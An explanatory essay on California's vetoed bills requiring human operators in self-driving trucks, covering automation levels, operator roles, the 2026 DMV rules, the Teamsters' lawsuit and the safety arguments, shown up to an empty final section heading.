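# Laws Requiring a Human Operator in Self-Driving Trucks: Safety Measure or Job Protection?

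## How automated trucks work and where people fit in

A self-driving truck has sensors and computers that can drive it on certain roads with nobody at the wheel. An operator mandate is a law or rule that requires the company running such a truck to keep a person on board. California's legislature passed such bills for heavy trucks in 2023 and 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. Supporters, led by labour unions, called the requirement a safety measure. Opponents, including companies that build the trucks, said its real purpose was to protect jobs.

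Trucks with empty cabs already haul freight elsewhere in the United States. The developer Aurora had 10 driverless routes across the southern states by July 2026, according to *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* (Lockridge, 2026). How much a person would add to such a truck depends on what the truck can do on its own and which of several different jobs the person would do.

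### Levels of automation

Engineers call the moment-to-moment work of driving the "dynamic driving task". It includes steering, braking, watching the road, signalling and choosing when to change lanes, but not picking the destination or departure time. An automated driving system is the hardware and software that together perform this entire task while switched on.

Driver assistance automates only part of driving. Adaptive cruise control keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead, and lane keeping corrects the steering, but the driver still has to watch the road, even when both are on. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a lay guide to the terminology, counts anyone who is expected to pay attention as still driving.

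The terminology comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts vehicles into six levels, from 0 to 5. Driver assistance goes up to Level 2, and automated driving systems start at Level 3.

At Level 3, the system drives by itself in certain conditions, and the person in the driver's seat may stop watching the road but must take over on request. *Levels of Automation*, from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, gives the example of a feature that works only in slow, dense traffic on a divided highway. When the traffic clears or the highway is about to end, the system alerts the driver in time to take over. In *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) calls this person a "fallback-ready user" and expects them to respond to a request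 from the system or to an evident failure in the vehicle. A Level 3 user is not responsible for catching objects that a working system has overlooked, though people often assume otherwise.

Level 4 removes the duty to take over. Each system has an operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which its makers intend it to work. If a Level 4 system breaks down or reaches the edge of that domain, it brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition without help. The DMV's testing rules, *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, define this as a "stable, stopped condition" that lowers the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The usual picture is a truck parked on the shoulder, though the definition leaves open where the vehicle stops. A Level 4 system may still send alerts to people on board, a point that Autonomous Vehicle International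 picked out in its coverage of an SAE update, but its safety cannot rest on anyone answering them. (Level 5 would drop the limits on where and when the system works. The trucks in this dispute are Level 4.)

An automation level describes how the system is designed, regardless of who is in the cab. Under the California rules, a vehicle still counts as autonomous when a person on board is watching it and ready to take over. A Level 4 truck, which is built to operate without a person, therefore remains Level 4 even when a law requires an operator on board.

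### One trip from Dallas to Houston

Aurora's first driverless route runs between a terminal south of Dallas and another north of Houston. The company's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes it in detail. Aurora published the report shortly before it took people out of the cab, so it is a developer's account of how the system should behave rather than a record of how it performed.

Staff inspect the truck and trailer at the Dallas terminal, and Aurora's control room dispatches the truck. Software blocks any route outside the operational design domain. Some limits depend on the weather. At launch Aurora would run without a person only in sustained winds of up to 25 miles per hour, and it keeps its trucks off icy roads.

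On the highway the truck cruises at 65 miles per hour and accelerates to 75 to merge or overtake. Cameras pick up signs, lane markings and the colour of traffic lights. Radar, which uses radio waves, works better in rain and fog. Lidar measures distance with laser light, and Aurora's long-range version can detect objects more than 450 metres away, about 15 seconds of travel at cruising speed. The software combines these readings with a detailed map to work out where the truck is and what surrounds it. A planning program then chooses a path, using both fixed rules, such as stopping at red lights, and behaviour learned from expert drivers, and keeps revising it as the traffic moves.

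Now suppose that the lidar at the front stops working halfway to Houston. If the trouble is only dirt, nozzles blast the lens with air and washer fluid and clear it in a fraction of a second. A dead sensor is more serious. Aurora rehearsed that case on Texas highways in June 2022, with two employees in the cab, and set out the steps in *Capability spotlight* (2022):

1. One of the employees cut off the data from the front centre lidar.
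2. The fault management system, software that runs constant health checks on the truck, registered the missing data and traced it to that sensor.
3. It classed the loss as a possible critical safety risk and selected a response.
4. The truck turned on its hazard lights, slowed down and began looking for a safe place to stop.
5. It found a wide enough shoulder, pulled over and stopped.

An employee then took the wheel and merged back into traffic, because the system had not yet learned to do that alone.

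By 2025 Aurora had changed its procedure so that a truck with a fault tries to leave the highway for a "preferred pullover" spot on a frontage road, where it is less likely to be hit and easier to recover. If the fault clears on the way, the truck continues to Houston. If it clears only after the truck has stopped, a specialist in the control room has to approve the restart. Torc, another developer, similarly prefers a truck stop or exit ramp to the highway shoulder, unless the fault is so serious that the truck has to pull over as soon as it safely can. The truck must still be able to steer and brake after something breaks, so Aurora fits backups for steering, braking, power and computing.

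Nobody has to touch the controls at any stage. A person in the control room may advise or clear the truck to move again, but the truck does not need their input to reach a safe state.

### Safety driver, human safety operator, observer, remote assistant

"A human in the truck" can mean several different jobs, though people in the dispute often speak of it as one. The jobs differ in what the person can see, what they can do, and how quickly they are expected to act.

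A **safety driver** is a company's test driver, who sits at the wheel and corrects a self-driving system that is still being tested. California DMV rules require this person to hold the right class of licence, sit in the driver's seat, supervise both the road and the system, and be able to take over "immediately". The safety driver watches the road through the windscreen and mirrors, as any trucker does. Aurora sometimes adds a co-pilot with a laptop that shows what the truck's system detects, so that the co-pilot can warn the driver if the system misses something, such as a pedestrian. The driver takes control by turning the wheel or pressing a pedal, with no handover period. Aurora trains its drivers to step in when they think an unsafe situation might develop, even without a warning. It also bans phone use and monitors drivers for distraction and fatigue.

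The term **human safety operator** comes from the California bills. *Autonomous vehicles* (2025), by the Senate Committee on Transportation, analyses a third bill, AB 33, which uses the shorter term "human operator" for a person who is trained to operate the vehicle and shut it off, and who meets every state and federal qualification for driving that type of vehicle. In a heavy truck, that means holding a commercial driver's licence. This person has the same view and controls as a safety driver, but would stay on through ordinary commercial service instead of leaving when testing ends. The committee's description gives no reaction time for the role, but the bill's author wanted someone able to intervene in "unexpected situations and emergencies", which in practice means reacting about as fast as a safety driver.

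An **observer** rides in the truck but has no duty to drive or to correct the system. Observers can see only what is visible from their seat, and they can take notes or report a problem afterwards. Takeover time doesn't apply to them because nobody expects them to take over. California's rules have no category for observers. The closest is "passenger", someone who has no role in operating or monitoring the vehicle. A truck with an observer in the front seat looks to other motorists as if it has a driver, but it depends on its automated system as much as a truck with nobody aboard.

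The **remote assistant** works off-site, usually in a control room, and advises the truck without steering it. Aurora's specialists can see the truck's sensor feeds and suggest what to do at, for instance, an unusual road closure. The automated system remains in control and acts on a suggestion only when it can do so safely. California also requires that assistants be able to bring a vehicle to a controlled stop in its path and keep it there. Staff must answer an emergency official's call about a heavy truck within 30 seconds, during which a truck at 65 miles per hour travels more than half a mile. Companies must also tell the DMV how long assistants take to respond and how much delay the communication link adds.

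A remote assistant needs only an ordinary driver's licence. The DMV has confirmed that a foreign licence is acceptable, which allows the work to move abroad, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Remote drivers, unlike remote assistants, steer and brake from a distance in real time. California holds remote drivers of heavy trucks to commercial driving standards and to the same limits on working hours as drivers in the cab. Aurora's platform does not allow remote driving.

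### What is left for a person on board to do

A Level 3 system sometimes needs a person to take over, so someone has to be there to do it. When a Level 4 system detects a fault or weather it cannot handle, it slows down or stops without needing a person to take over, so the truck should end up on the shoulder even if the person on board is asleep.

The remaining errors are those the system does not detect. Software can easily detect a dead lidar because the data stop arriving. It is much harder for it to detect that it has misinterpreted data from working sensors. Aurora's engineers have a category for dangerous situations that the designers never thought of, and their example is a truck hauling windmill blades. If nobody had considered loads of that shape, the system might track the vehicle wrongly and behave unsafely around it. Aurora's trucks have since met such loads, and the company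 says they know how to respond. When an error of this kind does occur, no health check fails and no alert sounds, so the truck keeps driving instead of pulling over.

A person on board can prevent that crash only by noticing the error unprompted and acting in time. They have to do this after hours in which the system may have made no mistakes, and people tend to check a machine less carefully once they rely on it, a tendency called automation complacency.

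A person could also do work outside the driving task, such as placing warning triangles behind a stopped truck, checking the load or talking to a police officer. None of this requires them to have been watching the road beforehand. A mandate might therefore serve two separate purposes, and a person could be good at one and poor at the other.

### Forms an operator mandate can take

The simplest form is a permanent requirement that every truck of a given type carry an operator, no matter how much the automated systems improve.

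A mandate can instead be temporary, or at least come with a date for reconsidering it. AB 33 would have the DMV report to the legislature by January 2031, or five years after testing began, on the technology's performance and its effects on public safety and employment. The DMV would recommend removing, changing or keeping the requirement, and legislators would hold a hearing, as the Senate Committee on Transportation explains. A review leaves the mandate in force until legislators vote to change it, whereas a sunset clause would end it on a fixed date unless they voted to renew it.

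California's current rules lift the requirement in stages. In *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the DMV explained that a manufacturer starts testing with a safety driver, moves on to driverless testing and only then applies for commercial deployment. For vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more, each testing stage requires at least 500,000 miles. The law firm Covington puts the total at a million miles before driverless deployment, of which 200,000 must be in California. The manufacturer must also submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for its intended use. A company that wants to change the approved conditions of its driverless testing must first have logged 250,000 miles with safety drivers.

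A mandate can also depend on the cargo. AB 33 covers deliveries of commercial goods to homes, and to businesses for their own use or for retail sale, whatever the size of the vehicle. A driverless truck moving freight between two depots could fall outside it, although the committee found the word "use" unclear enough that it could cover goods a business merely stores. The DMV's rules ban automated driving for hazardous materials, bulk liquids, oversize loads and household moves, even with an operator in the cab.

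Under a staged mandate, regulators can also reinstate the requirement for a person on board. According to the California State Assembly paper, the DMV's new enforcement powers include ordering a test driver or support staff back on board under certain conditions. The manufacturer can ask the DMV to lift the order by submitting data on how it has fixed the problem.

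## California's vetoed bills and the rules that followed

### The 2012 law and the weight limit

In 2012 California's legislature passed SB 1298, which allowed companies to test automated vehicles on public roads with a driver and left the detailed rules to the DMV. The law gave the DMV until January 2015 to set out how a manufacturer could apply to run such vehicles outside testing. The DMV had to approve an application once it found that the vehicles were safe and that the applicant had met its rules. For vehicles that could run with nobody inside, the DMV could add any requirement it thought necessary for safety.

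The DMV issued rules for testing with a driver in 2014 and for driverless vehicles in 2018, but excluded vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more. According to the Assembly Committee on Transportation's *AB 316* (2023), a staff analysis for legislators, the DMV did so because heavier vehicles can do much more damage in a collision. A loaded big rig can weigh up to 80,000 pounds, but the threshold was low enough that the ban also covered many box trucks and buses.

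The ban was the DMV's own rule, so the DMV could lift it without a new law. The ban applied even to trucks with a test driver at the wheel, so a bill requiring an operator would change nothing on the road while the ban stood. Once the DMV allowed heavy trucks, such a bill would prevent it from letting them run without an operator.

Legislators had already proposed two bills to regulate automated vehicles, but both died in committee. A 2017 bill would have required the DMV to write standards for automated freight vehicles by September 2018. A 2019 bill would have required an operator on every fully automated transit vehicle until January 2025.

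### AB 316 and the first veto

Assemblymember Cecilia Aguiar-Curry introduced AB 316 on 26 January 2023, one day before the DMV held a public workshop on whether to lift its ban. The outside groups that co-sponsored the bill included the California Labor Federation and a state board of the Amalgamated Transit Union. The bill would have required a human safety operator to be physically present in any automated vehicle of 10,000 pounds or more while it was being tested or carrying goods or passengers.

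AB 316 set the same training and licence requirements for this operator as AB 33 later would, but it gave little detail about the job. It did not require the operator to sit in the driver's seat, watch the road or be ready to take over within a set time, though Aguiar-Curry described the operator as someone who would "supervise" the vehicle and respond to emergencies.

The final version of AB 316 also called for a DMV report on safety and employment, and the DMV would have needed the legislature's approval before letting trucks run without an operator. The Assembly passed the bill 69-4 and the Senate 36-2.

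Committee staff saw the bill as a choice between trusting the DMV to decide when a heavy vehicle was ready to run without a person and giving legislators a say. The staff gave reasons to doubt the DMV, all involving driverless cars, mostly in San Francisco. At least five cars had stopped working for hours. One had driven several hundred feet away from a police stop, at night and without headlights. The robotaxi company Cruise had recalled 80 vehicles because of a crash that injured two people, although police put most of the blame on the other driver. By March 2023 the DMV had never suspended or revoked a deployment permit over the way a company's vehicles drove, and it had often given companies longer operating hours within weeks of such incidents.

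The DMV also lacked information. San Francisco officials learned of many stalled cars from emergency calls. Companies with a testing permit had to report disengagements, which are occasions when the automated system is switched off for safety, but companies with a deployment permit did not. The stalled cars are better evidence of how closely the DMV had been supervising the companies it licensed than of how automated trucks would drive, because a car blocking a city street is a different problem from a truck on a highway.

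The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association and the California Chamber of Commerce, which led the opposition, argued that the legislature had left this decision to safety experts in 2012. They wanted the DMV to finish its work on heavy vehicles and called the bill a "one-size-fits all technology ban".

Newsom vetoed AB 316 on 22 September 2023, calling it "unnecessary" because existing law already gave the DMV enough authority (Newsom, 2023). The DMV consulted the California Highway Patrol and federal regulators, monitored vehicles on the road and could suspend or revoke permits. It was also preparing rules for heavy vehicles, and Newsom expected a draft "in the coming months".

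In his veto message, Newsom also cited a state task force on the future of work, which had included the Teamsters. He directed the state's labour agency to consult interested groups in 2024 and recommend ways to reduce the effect of automated trucks on employment.

Newsom was right that SB 1298 gave the DMV the power to regulate these trucks. That only partly answered the committee staff, who had asked whether the DMV would use this power well. Newsom also did not argue that requiring an operator would not make trucks safer. His first veto left that question open and kept the decision with the DMV.

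### AB 2286 and the second veto

Ten days after the veto, a car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car stopped, then moved off and drove over her. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits about three weeks later, after learning that the company had not shown it the full crash video. Supporters of an operator requirement could point to the delay and to the DMV's dependence on what Cruise chose to show it. But the DMV had used the power that Newsom said it had.

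Aguiar-Curry returned in 2024 with AB 2286, which Newsom later called "nearly identical" to AB 316. The Assembly Committee on Transportation's *AB 2286* (2024) describes the version of April 2024, in which a heavy truck could lose its operator only after a long series of steps:

1. Companies would test their trucks with an operator on board and report collisions and disengagements to the DMV.
2. By January 2030, or five years after testing began, the DMV would send the legislature a report and recommendation like those that AB 33 later called for.
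3. The legislature would hold an oversight hearing.
4. At least one year would pass.
5. The legislature and the governor would expressly authorise trucks without operators.
6. The DMV could then issue a permit for commercial service without an operator.

On that timetable, driverless freight would probably have started in 2031 at the earliest. It might never have started, because legislators did not have to hold the vote in step 5, even if the DMV recommended dropping the requirement.

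AB 2286 would also have made the DMV's report harder to write. It would have banned driverless testing as well as driverless deliveries, so every truck the DMV observed in California would have had a person on board who could correct its mistakes. To judge how the trucks would perform without an operator, the DMV would have needed evidence from other states, or simulations of what would have happened if the person on board had not stepped in.

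The industry groups made much the same case as before. They argued that the bill would disrupt the DMV's process after only two workshops on heavy vehicles and before there was a draft to comment on. They also quoted the state's Department of Finance, which had doubted in 2023 that a statute was "the most appropriate pathway" given the DMV's experience. Committee staff rejected the claim that the bill banned the technology. They wrote that automated trucks could still use the roads as long as someone was on board, and that aircraft and some transit vehicles also keep human operators as a backup.

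The DMV published its draft on 30 August 2024, about eleven months after Newsom promised one. On 27 September, Newsom vetoed AB 2286. This time Newsom (2024) relied heavily on comparison with other places, writing that thirty-five jurisdictions, including Texas, Arizona and Nevada, had authorised testing of heavy automated vehicles and that California was the only state to "actively prohibit" them.

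This comparison was a better argument against the DMV's ban, a policy of Newsom's own administration, than against AB 2286, because the bill would have allowed testing with an operator on board. A count of places that allow testing does not show how many allow it without a driver, though AB 2286 would have left California stricter than a state like Texas, where trucks can run with empty cabs.

Newsom's other main reason for the veto was the draft rules, which he called the country's "most comprehensive standards" for heavy automated vehicles in his message. The draft proposed phased permits, minimum test mileage and more reporting, and would have restricted the trucks to roads with speed limits of at least 50 miles per hour.

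Newsom again refused to treat worker protection and innovation as opposites. He wrote that his office had offered "multiple rounds of suggested amendments" to the bill, but that its backers had not accepted them. He did not describe the amendments, so it is hard to tell how close the two sides came to a compromise. He also did not say what had become of the labour agency's work on jobs.

### AB 33 and its narrower target

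AB 316 and AB 2286 applied to vehicles based on their weight. Aguiar-Curry's third bill, AB 33, instead covered deliveries to homes and businesses by vehicles of any size, so even a small parcel van would have needed a person on board. The DMV had originally excluded heavy vehicles because of the damage they could do in a crash, but that reason alone could not justify a bill that also covered small vans.

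AB 33 had sponsors from both parties, though it passed the Assembly by a smaller margin than AB 316. LegiScan's *CA AB33* records a 57-7 Assembly vote on 29 May 2025, with 15 members absent. The Senate's transport committee approved the bill 10-3 in June, and a second committee passed it 5-2 on 29 August, leaving only a full Senate vote.

The Senate had not voted on AB 33 by 9 September, when Senator Gonzalez asked to move it to the inactive file, which holds bills that are ready for a floor vote but won't get one yet. A senator could still bring it back at any time in the same two-year session. LegiScan showed no further action as of June 2026. Any bill still on the file when the session ended in November 2026 lapsed, so supporters need a new bill to revive the idea.

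### The 2026 rules

While AB 33 moved through the legislature, the DMV was finishing its rules. It formally proposed them in April 2025, held a hearing in San Francisco in June and released two revised versions for comment that winter. California's Office of Administrative Law, which reviews new state regulations, approved the final text on 28 April 2026, ending the ban on heavy self-driving vehicles.

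California requires a company to complete 500,000 test miles with a safety driver and then another 500,000 without one. In each phase, up to 400,000 miles can come from other states if the company gives California the same reports on that driving. At least 100,000 must be driven in California, in the area and conditions where the company plans to operate.

Ten trucks that each drove 500 miles a day could cover the California share of one phase in 20 days, and the full 500,000 miles in 100. It would take longer in practice, because the miles have to cover all the conditions in which the system is meant to work, and a company would have to wait for some of them, such as fog. Still, a developer with a large operation in Texas could meet the mileage requirement fairly quickly, while AB 2286 would have held it back for years, however well its trucks performed.

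The required half a million miles is also too little to show that a truck is safer than a human driver, though it can expose a plainly bad system. Committee staff had quoted figures from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, showing about one death and 77 injuries per 100 million miles of American driving in 2013. At those rates, 500,000 miles of ordinary driving would produce about 0.4 injuries and 0.005 deaths. A truck could complete a phase without hurting anyone and still be several times more dangerous than average.

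The rules therefore depend heavily on the safety case, in which a company must show the California DMV that its automated driving system does not pose an "unreasonable risk" of a crash or injury. The company has to explain, among other things, how it tests the system, what it learns from incidents, how it protects the truck from hackers and how its remote staff work. The rules suggest that it also explain how its testing covers "unknown unsafe scenarios", which are dangers that nobody has thought of yet. A person on board might be most needed in these scenarios.

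The DMV asks for a "comprehensive description" of the safety case rather than all the evidence, since the full material can be long and highly technical. It may bring in outside experts to review what it receives. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the DMV acknowledged that no single overarching safety standard exists for automated driving. Companies choose which standards to follow and must explain how they applied them. They can therefore use methods that suit their own system, but much depends on how strongly the DMV's reviewers challenge what companies submit.

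The later rules are more specific about the temporary safety driver than AB 316 was about its permanent operator. They require the driver to watch the road and be ready to take over, and they exclude anyone who was at fault in an injury crash in the past three years or has a drink-driving conviction from the past ten. Drivers of heavy trucks must also obey the usual limits on working hours and join a drug and alcohol testing programme. Their training must include practice at recovering from hazardous situations.

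The DMV also dropped disengagement reports, which AB 2286 would have required for heavy vehicles, because it thought they gave no "meaningful safety insights". A company's total could be high because its system was poor or because its drivers were careful, and the totals did not separate the two. Companies now report a takeover only when the driver was responding to a malfunction or degraded performance that kept the system from driving reliably.

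The new reports should contain less noise, but the state will no longer receive reports of drivers taking over as a precaution. Some of those drivers may have caught a mistake the system missed. A full record of such cases, with a reconstruction of what the truck would otherwise have done, would be some of the best available evidence on whether a person in the cab prevents crashes. Companies can still keep such records themselves.

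The final rules dropped the 50-mile-per-hour minimum that Newsom had cited in the second veto. They keep heavy trucks off local streets with a posted limit of 25 miles per hour or lower, unless the street allows vehicles of that weight and lies on a direct route between non-residential sites such as freight hubs, warehouses and fuelling stations. The DMV defines a direct route as "the most efficient path of travel" between two such sites, without detours or stops except for safety, servicing or legal compliance.

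The 2024 draft would have barred driverless trucks from streets with a 35-mile-per-hour limit, but the final rules allow them on those streets if the route is legal for a truck of that size. The California DMV kept a restriction on the slowest streets because residential neighbourhoods, school zones and city centres are harder to drive in. It dropped a plan to make companies submit every route in advance after they objected that the list would be a burden to maintain. The change makes it easier to run driverless trucks from a highway to a warehouse, but it weakens one of the safeguards that Newsom had cited as a reason to reject AB 2286.

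The rules also change enforcement in response to complaints legislators heard in 2023. Police can now issue a notice to the manufacturer when an automated vehicle breaks a traffic law. The California DMV can also limit a company's fleet size, locations or speeds, or the weather in which its trucks may run, without suspending its permit. Regulators may be more willing to use these smaller penalties than to shut a company down.

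The industry won the main point of the dispute, however. Once a company has driven the required miles and submitted its safety case, the DMV decides whether the truck can run without a person on board, and neither the legislature nor the governor has to approve.

### The Teamsters' lawsuit and the first permits

On 5 August 2026 Teamsters California, the state's branch of the truck drivers' union, filed a writ petition against the new rules in Alameda Superior Court. A writ petition asks a court to make a public agency follow the law. DiFeliciantonio (2026) reported in *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules* that the union was suing the DMV as well as several other state agencies and their leaders. The union wants the court to stop the DMV from enforcing the rules and to declare that the state adopted them in error.

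The legal claims concern how the DMV made the rules. California agencies must assess how a proposed regulation will affect jobs and businesses in the state. *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026) reports the union's argument that the DMV sidestepped requirements to study and publish the economic impact of driverless heavy trucks. The union also argues that the DMV did not properly weigh the risk to other road users.

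Teamsters California (2026) announced the suit as a way to "protect public from driverless truck dangers", while in the lawsuit it calls the rules "an existential threat" to hundreds of thousands of union jobs. An economic impact claim lets the union raise jobs directly in court, because the judge can rule on whether the DMV did the required analysis without deciding whether protecting jobs is a good reason to keep a person in the truck.

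A win would not necessarily keep driverless trucks out permanently. If the judge found only that the analysis was inadequate, the DMV could redo it and adopt similar rules again. In the meantime, repealing the rules would presumably bring back the old ban on heavy vehicles, which was stricter than the bills Newsom vetoed because it kept out even self-driving trucks with a driver at the wheel.

While the case was pending, the DMV issued the first heavy-truck permits, to Aurora and its rival Kodiak, within days of the filing. Popa reported that by 17 August Kodiak had a handful of trucks on the road, mostly around its office in Mountain View. Lockridge (2026) reported in *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules* that Aurora was preparing to start.

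Both permits require a safety driver behind the wheel. Popa also lists the limit on slow streets among their conditions, though the DMV's statement of reasons ties that limit to driverless testing and deployment. For now, every automated heavy truck in California has a person on board, as AB 316 and AB 2286 would have required, but the current rules let the two companies qualify to operate without one. For Aurora, which already runs driverless trucks in other states, the 100,000 California miles in each phase may be the slowest part of qualifying.

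In November 2026, California elected Xavier Becerra, also a Democrat, to succeed Newsom as governor (Kuang, 2026, *It's official*). The DMV will answer to Becerra once he takes office in January 2027, and his administration could defend the rules in court, settle with the Teamsters or start rewriting the rules. He will also decide whether to sign any new operator bill that legislators pass.

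## The case that a human operator makes trucks safer

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Driverless trucks on California highways?* (2023), legislators who backed California's AB 316 argued that they had seen no evidence that automated trucks were safe and that the technology still had too many faults to try out on big rigs. In the meantime, they wanted a trained person on board as a backup. Supporters of the California bills did not claim that automated trucks drive worse than people.

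Aguiar-Curry, the Teamsters and the California Labor Federation made most of the safety case. The League of California Cities, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors and an association of highway patrol officers also backed AB 2286. The California Senate Transportation Committee's *AB 33* (2025) lists a motorcyclists' group and the Consumer Federation of California among that bill's supporters. Few members of these other groups drive trucks for a living, so their support is hard to explain as a wish to protect trucking jobs.

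### The weight of the truck

San Francisco's robotaxis mostly caused traffic jams and minor injuries. Supporters of requiring a human operator argued that the same mistakes would be more dangerous in an 80,000-pound truck. Aguiar-Curry told a Senate hearing that the trucks weigh "an extra 76,000 pounds" and travel much faster, according to Transport Topics' *Driverless Trucks Face Regulatory Opposition in California*. Peter Finn of Teamsters California said they weigh up to 16 times as much as a robotaxi and that the dangers grow "exponentially".

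A moving vehicle's energy rises in proportion to its weight and to the square of its speed, so the growth is steep, though not exponential. Finn's figure implies a car of about 5,000 pounds, so a fully loaded truck at 65 miles per hour carries roughly 75 times the energy of that car at 30. The truck also takes longer to stop. The people at risk are mostly in other vehicles or on foot. According to the Assembly Committee on Transportation, 83% of those who die in large-truck crashes were not in the truck.

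The Labor Federation gave the example of a big rig that brakes suddenly on a freeway and causes a pile-up. Robotaxis had already shown a milder form of this fault. Federal regulators investigated Cruise in 2023 over needless hard braking, after other drivers had rear-ended its cars, and closed the case once the company corrected its software. But a person on board could do little about this fault, because the truck would already have slowed by the time they noticed the braking.

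A truck's weight makes every mistake more dangerous, including the operator's. That is a good reason to take extra precautions with trucks, but supporters still have to show that an operator makes them safer.

### An unproven record

Aguiar-Curry put the burden of proof on the companies. In remarks quoted by the trade publication The Trucker, she said legislators would support driverless trucks "when this industry proves to me, my colleagues, and our constituents" that they are safer. The industry answered in 2023 that driverless trucks had not had a fatal crash in the states that allowed them. But fatal crashes are so rare per mile that a small fleet could easily avoid one by luck.

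Companies also often cited a federal figure that human error causes 94% of collisions, which suggests that removing the human would prevent nearly all of them. Committee staff countered with an estimate from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund. The institute expected that seeing better and never being drunk or asleep would let automated vehicles avoid only about a third of the crashes that human error causes. To avoid the rest, companies would have to program the vehicles to put safety ahead of speed and convenience.

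Automated trucks also have less human error to eliminate than automated cars do. In fatal crashes in 2020, investigators recorded at least one driver-related factor, such as speeding, for 32% of the large-truck drivers and 55% of the car drivers.

The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA), which represents truckers who own their vehicles, made a similar argument. Its president, Todd Spencer, wrote to Aguiar-Curry that legislators needed more data on how automated vehicles would perform, according to Land Line's *California Senate panel pauses autonomous trucks restriction* (2023). The association accepted that the vehicles might improve safety in some conditions but expected them to create new risks.

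In March 2026 Spencer opposed a federal bill, H.R. 7390, because it would allow driverless 80,000-pound trucks based on the "unverified assertions" of companies that stand to profit, The Trucker reported. The bill would require companies to write a safety case but would not require the federal government to check it. The objection is weaker in California, where the DMV reviews at least a description of each safety case.

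Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, has complained for years about weak oversight. In testimony to Congress, Chase (2022) called other road users "unknowing and unwitting participants" in tests of experimental technology, and partly blamed the lack of federal performance standards. The group's 2026 poll found that 85% of Americans were concerned about driverless trucks. But according to the California State Assembly, 61% of respondents said minimum government safety requirements would address their concerns about automated vehicles. A worried public may therefore accept driverless trucks if the government sets and enforces a safety standard.

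### What the designers did not foresee

The main safety argument for the bills is that a person can handle situations that nobody programmed the truck for. "You cannot program instinct into a computer," Mike Fry, a truck driver with 27 years' experience, told the crowd at the launch of AB 316 (Beam, 2023, *California explores allowing self-driving semitrucks despite stiff opposition*). He described a time when a car lost control and became wedged under his trailer. He knew not to brake hard. He moved slowly to the side of the road and drove along a line of bushes until they knocked the car loose.

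In a similar but grimmer case in October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi stopped and then dragged a pedestrian 20 feet. A human driver who had seen her fall would almost certainly have kept the car stopped.

In both cases someone or something was trapped under the vehicle, and the right response depended on knowing that. Neither case required split-second reactions, since Fry had time to look for bushes and the Cruise car had already stopped. A human backup is most useful in emergencies like these, which unfold slowly and look obviously wrong to a person. Stepping in is harder when a truck misjudges an obstacle at 65 miles per hour. Fry was also driving at the time, whereas an operator might have spent hours just watching.

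When a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights on 20 December 2025, robotaxis run by Waymo, Google's sister company, stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to have cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. Remote assistants can handle an occasional stalled vehicle, but a problem that stops hundreds at once can overwhelm them. With a driver in each car, most of the cars could have driven away.

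Waymo has since updated its software to handle dark traffic lights better, but the next mass failure may have a different cause. Assemblymember Laurie Davies, a Republican, worried about a truck stopping on a stretch of Interstate 5 where traffic has no way around it.

The Labor Federation also wanted someone on board who could take over if hackers seized control of a truck. That would help only if the steering and brakes still responded to the person.

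### When a backup reduces crashes

A simple formula shows what has to be true for the backup argument to work. It has three quantities:

- *F* is the number of system errors per million miles that would end in a crash if nobody stepped in.
- *c* is the catch rate, the share of those errors that the person corrects in time.
- *I* is the number of crashes per million miles that the person causes, for example by grabbing the wheel when the truck was already steering around an obstacle.

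A self-driving truck with nobody on board crashes at a rate of *F*. A human operator prevents a fraction *c* of those crashes but causes others at a rate of *I*, so the operator makes the truck safer only if *cF* is greater than *I*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a poor self-driving system makes 10 dangerous errors per million miles, and that a human operator catches half of them but causes one crash over the same distance. The combined rate falls from 10 to 10 × 0.5 + 1 = 6 per million miles, so the operator is well worth having.

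Now suppose the system makes only one dangerous error per million miles. The person catches a fifth of such errors and still causes one crash. The crash rate rises from 1 to 1 × 0.8 + 1 = 1.8 per million miles. Better training would not reverse this result, because even someone who caught every error would cause as many crashes as they prevented.

The second result depends heavily on *I*. An operator who rarely touches the controls has few chances to cause a crash. If *I* were 0.1 instead of 1, the rate with a person on board would be 0.9, slightly lower than with an empty cab. So anyone who claims that operators make good trucks more dangerous needs evidence about the crashes operators cause as well as the errors they miss.

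The truck's weight does not appear in the formula. If the crashes an operator prevents are about as severe as the ones they cause, a heavier truck makes both worse by the same factor. Greater weight then increases the operator's effect on safety without changing whether that effect is good or bad.

The catch rate, *c*, is lower in the second case because it may well fall as the system improves. An operator who hasn't seen a mistake for months may stop looking for them, which is known as automation complacency. Engineers also tend to fix the frequent and obvious errors first, and those that remain may be sudden or hard for a person to spot too. Between the two cases, the system's errors fall by a factor of 10, but the crashes that the operator prevents fall by a factor of 25, from 5 to 0.2.

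Supporters can reply that nobody yet knows *F*, so a legislator can't tell which of the two cases describes the trucks on the road. If the legislator thinks the cases are equally likely, the expected rate is 3.9 crashes per million miles with an operator and 5.5 without. The operator prevents four crashes per million miles if the system is poor and adds only 0.8 if it is good. With these numbers, an operator is worth requiring if the chance that the system is poor exceeds one in six.

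This is the supporters' strongest argument, and it doesn't depend on operators being especially good at their job. But it supports only a temporary requirement. As evidence builds up that the system performs well, it becomes less likely that the system is poor, and at some point operators add more risk than they remove or make too little difference to matter.

The bills' timetables fit this reasoning, since they called for a review after about five years of testing. Aguiar-Curry's initial estimate did not fit it, because she said when she announced AB 316 that fully self-driving trucks might be ready in "30 or 40 years". Aurora took people out of its cabs in Texas little more than two years later. This shows how hard it is to put a date on such a rule in advance, though it does not prove that Aurora's trucks are safe enough.

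### Who decides when the trucks are ready

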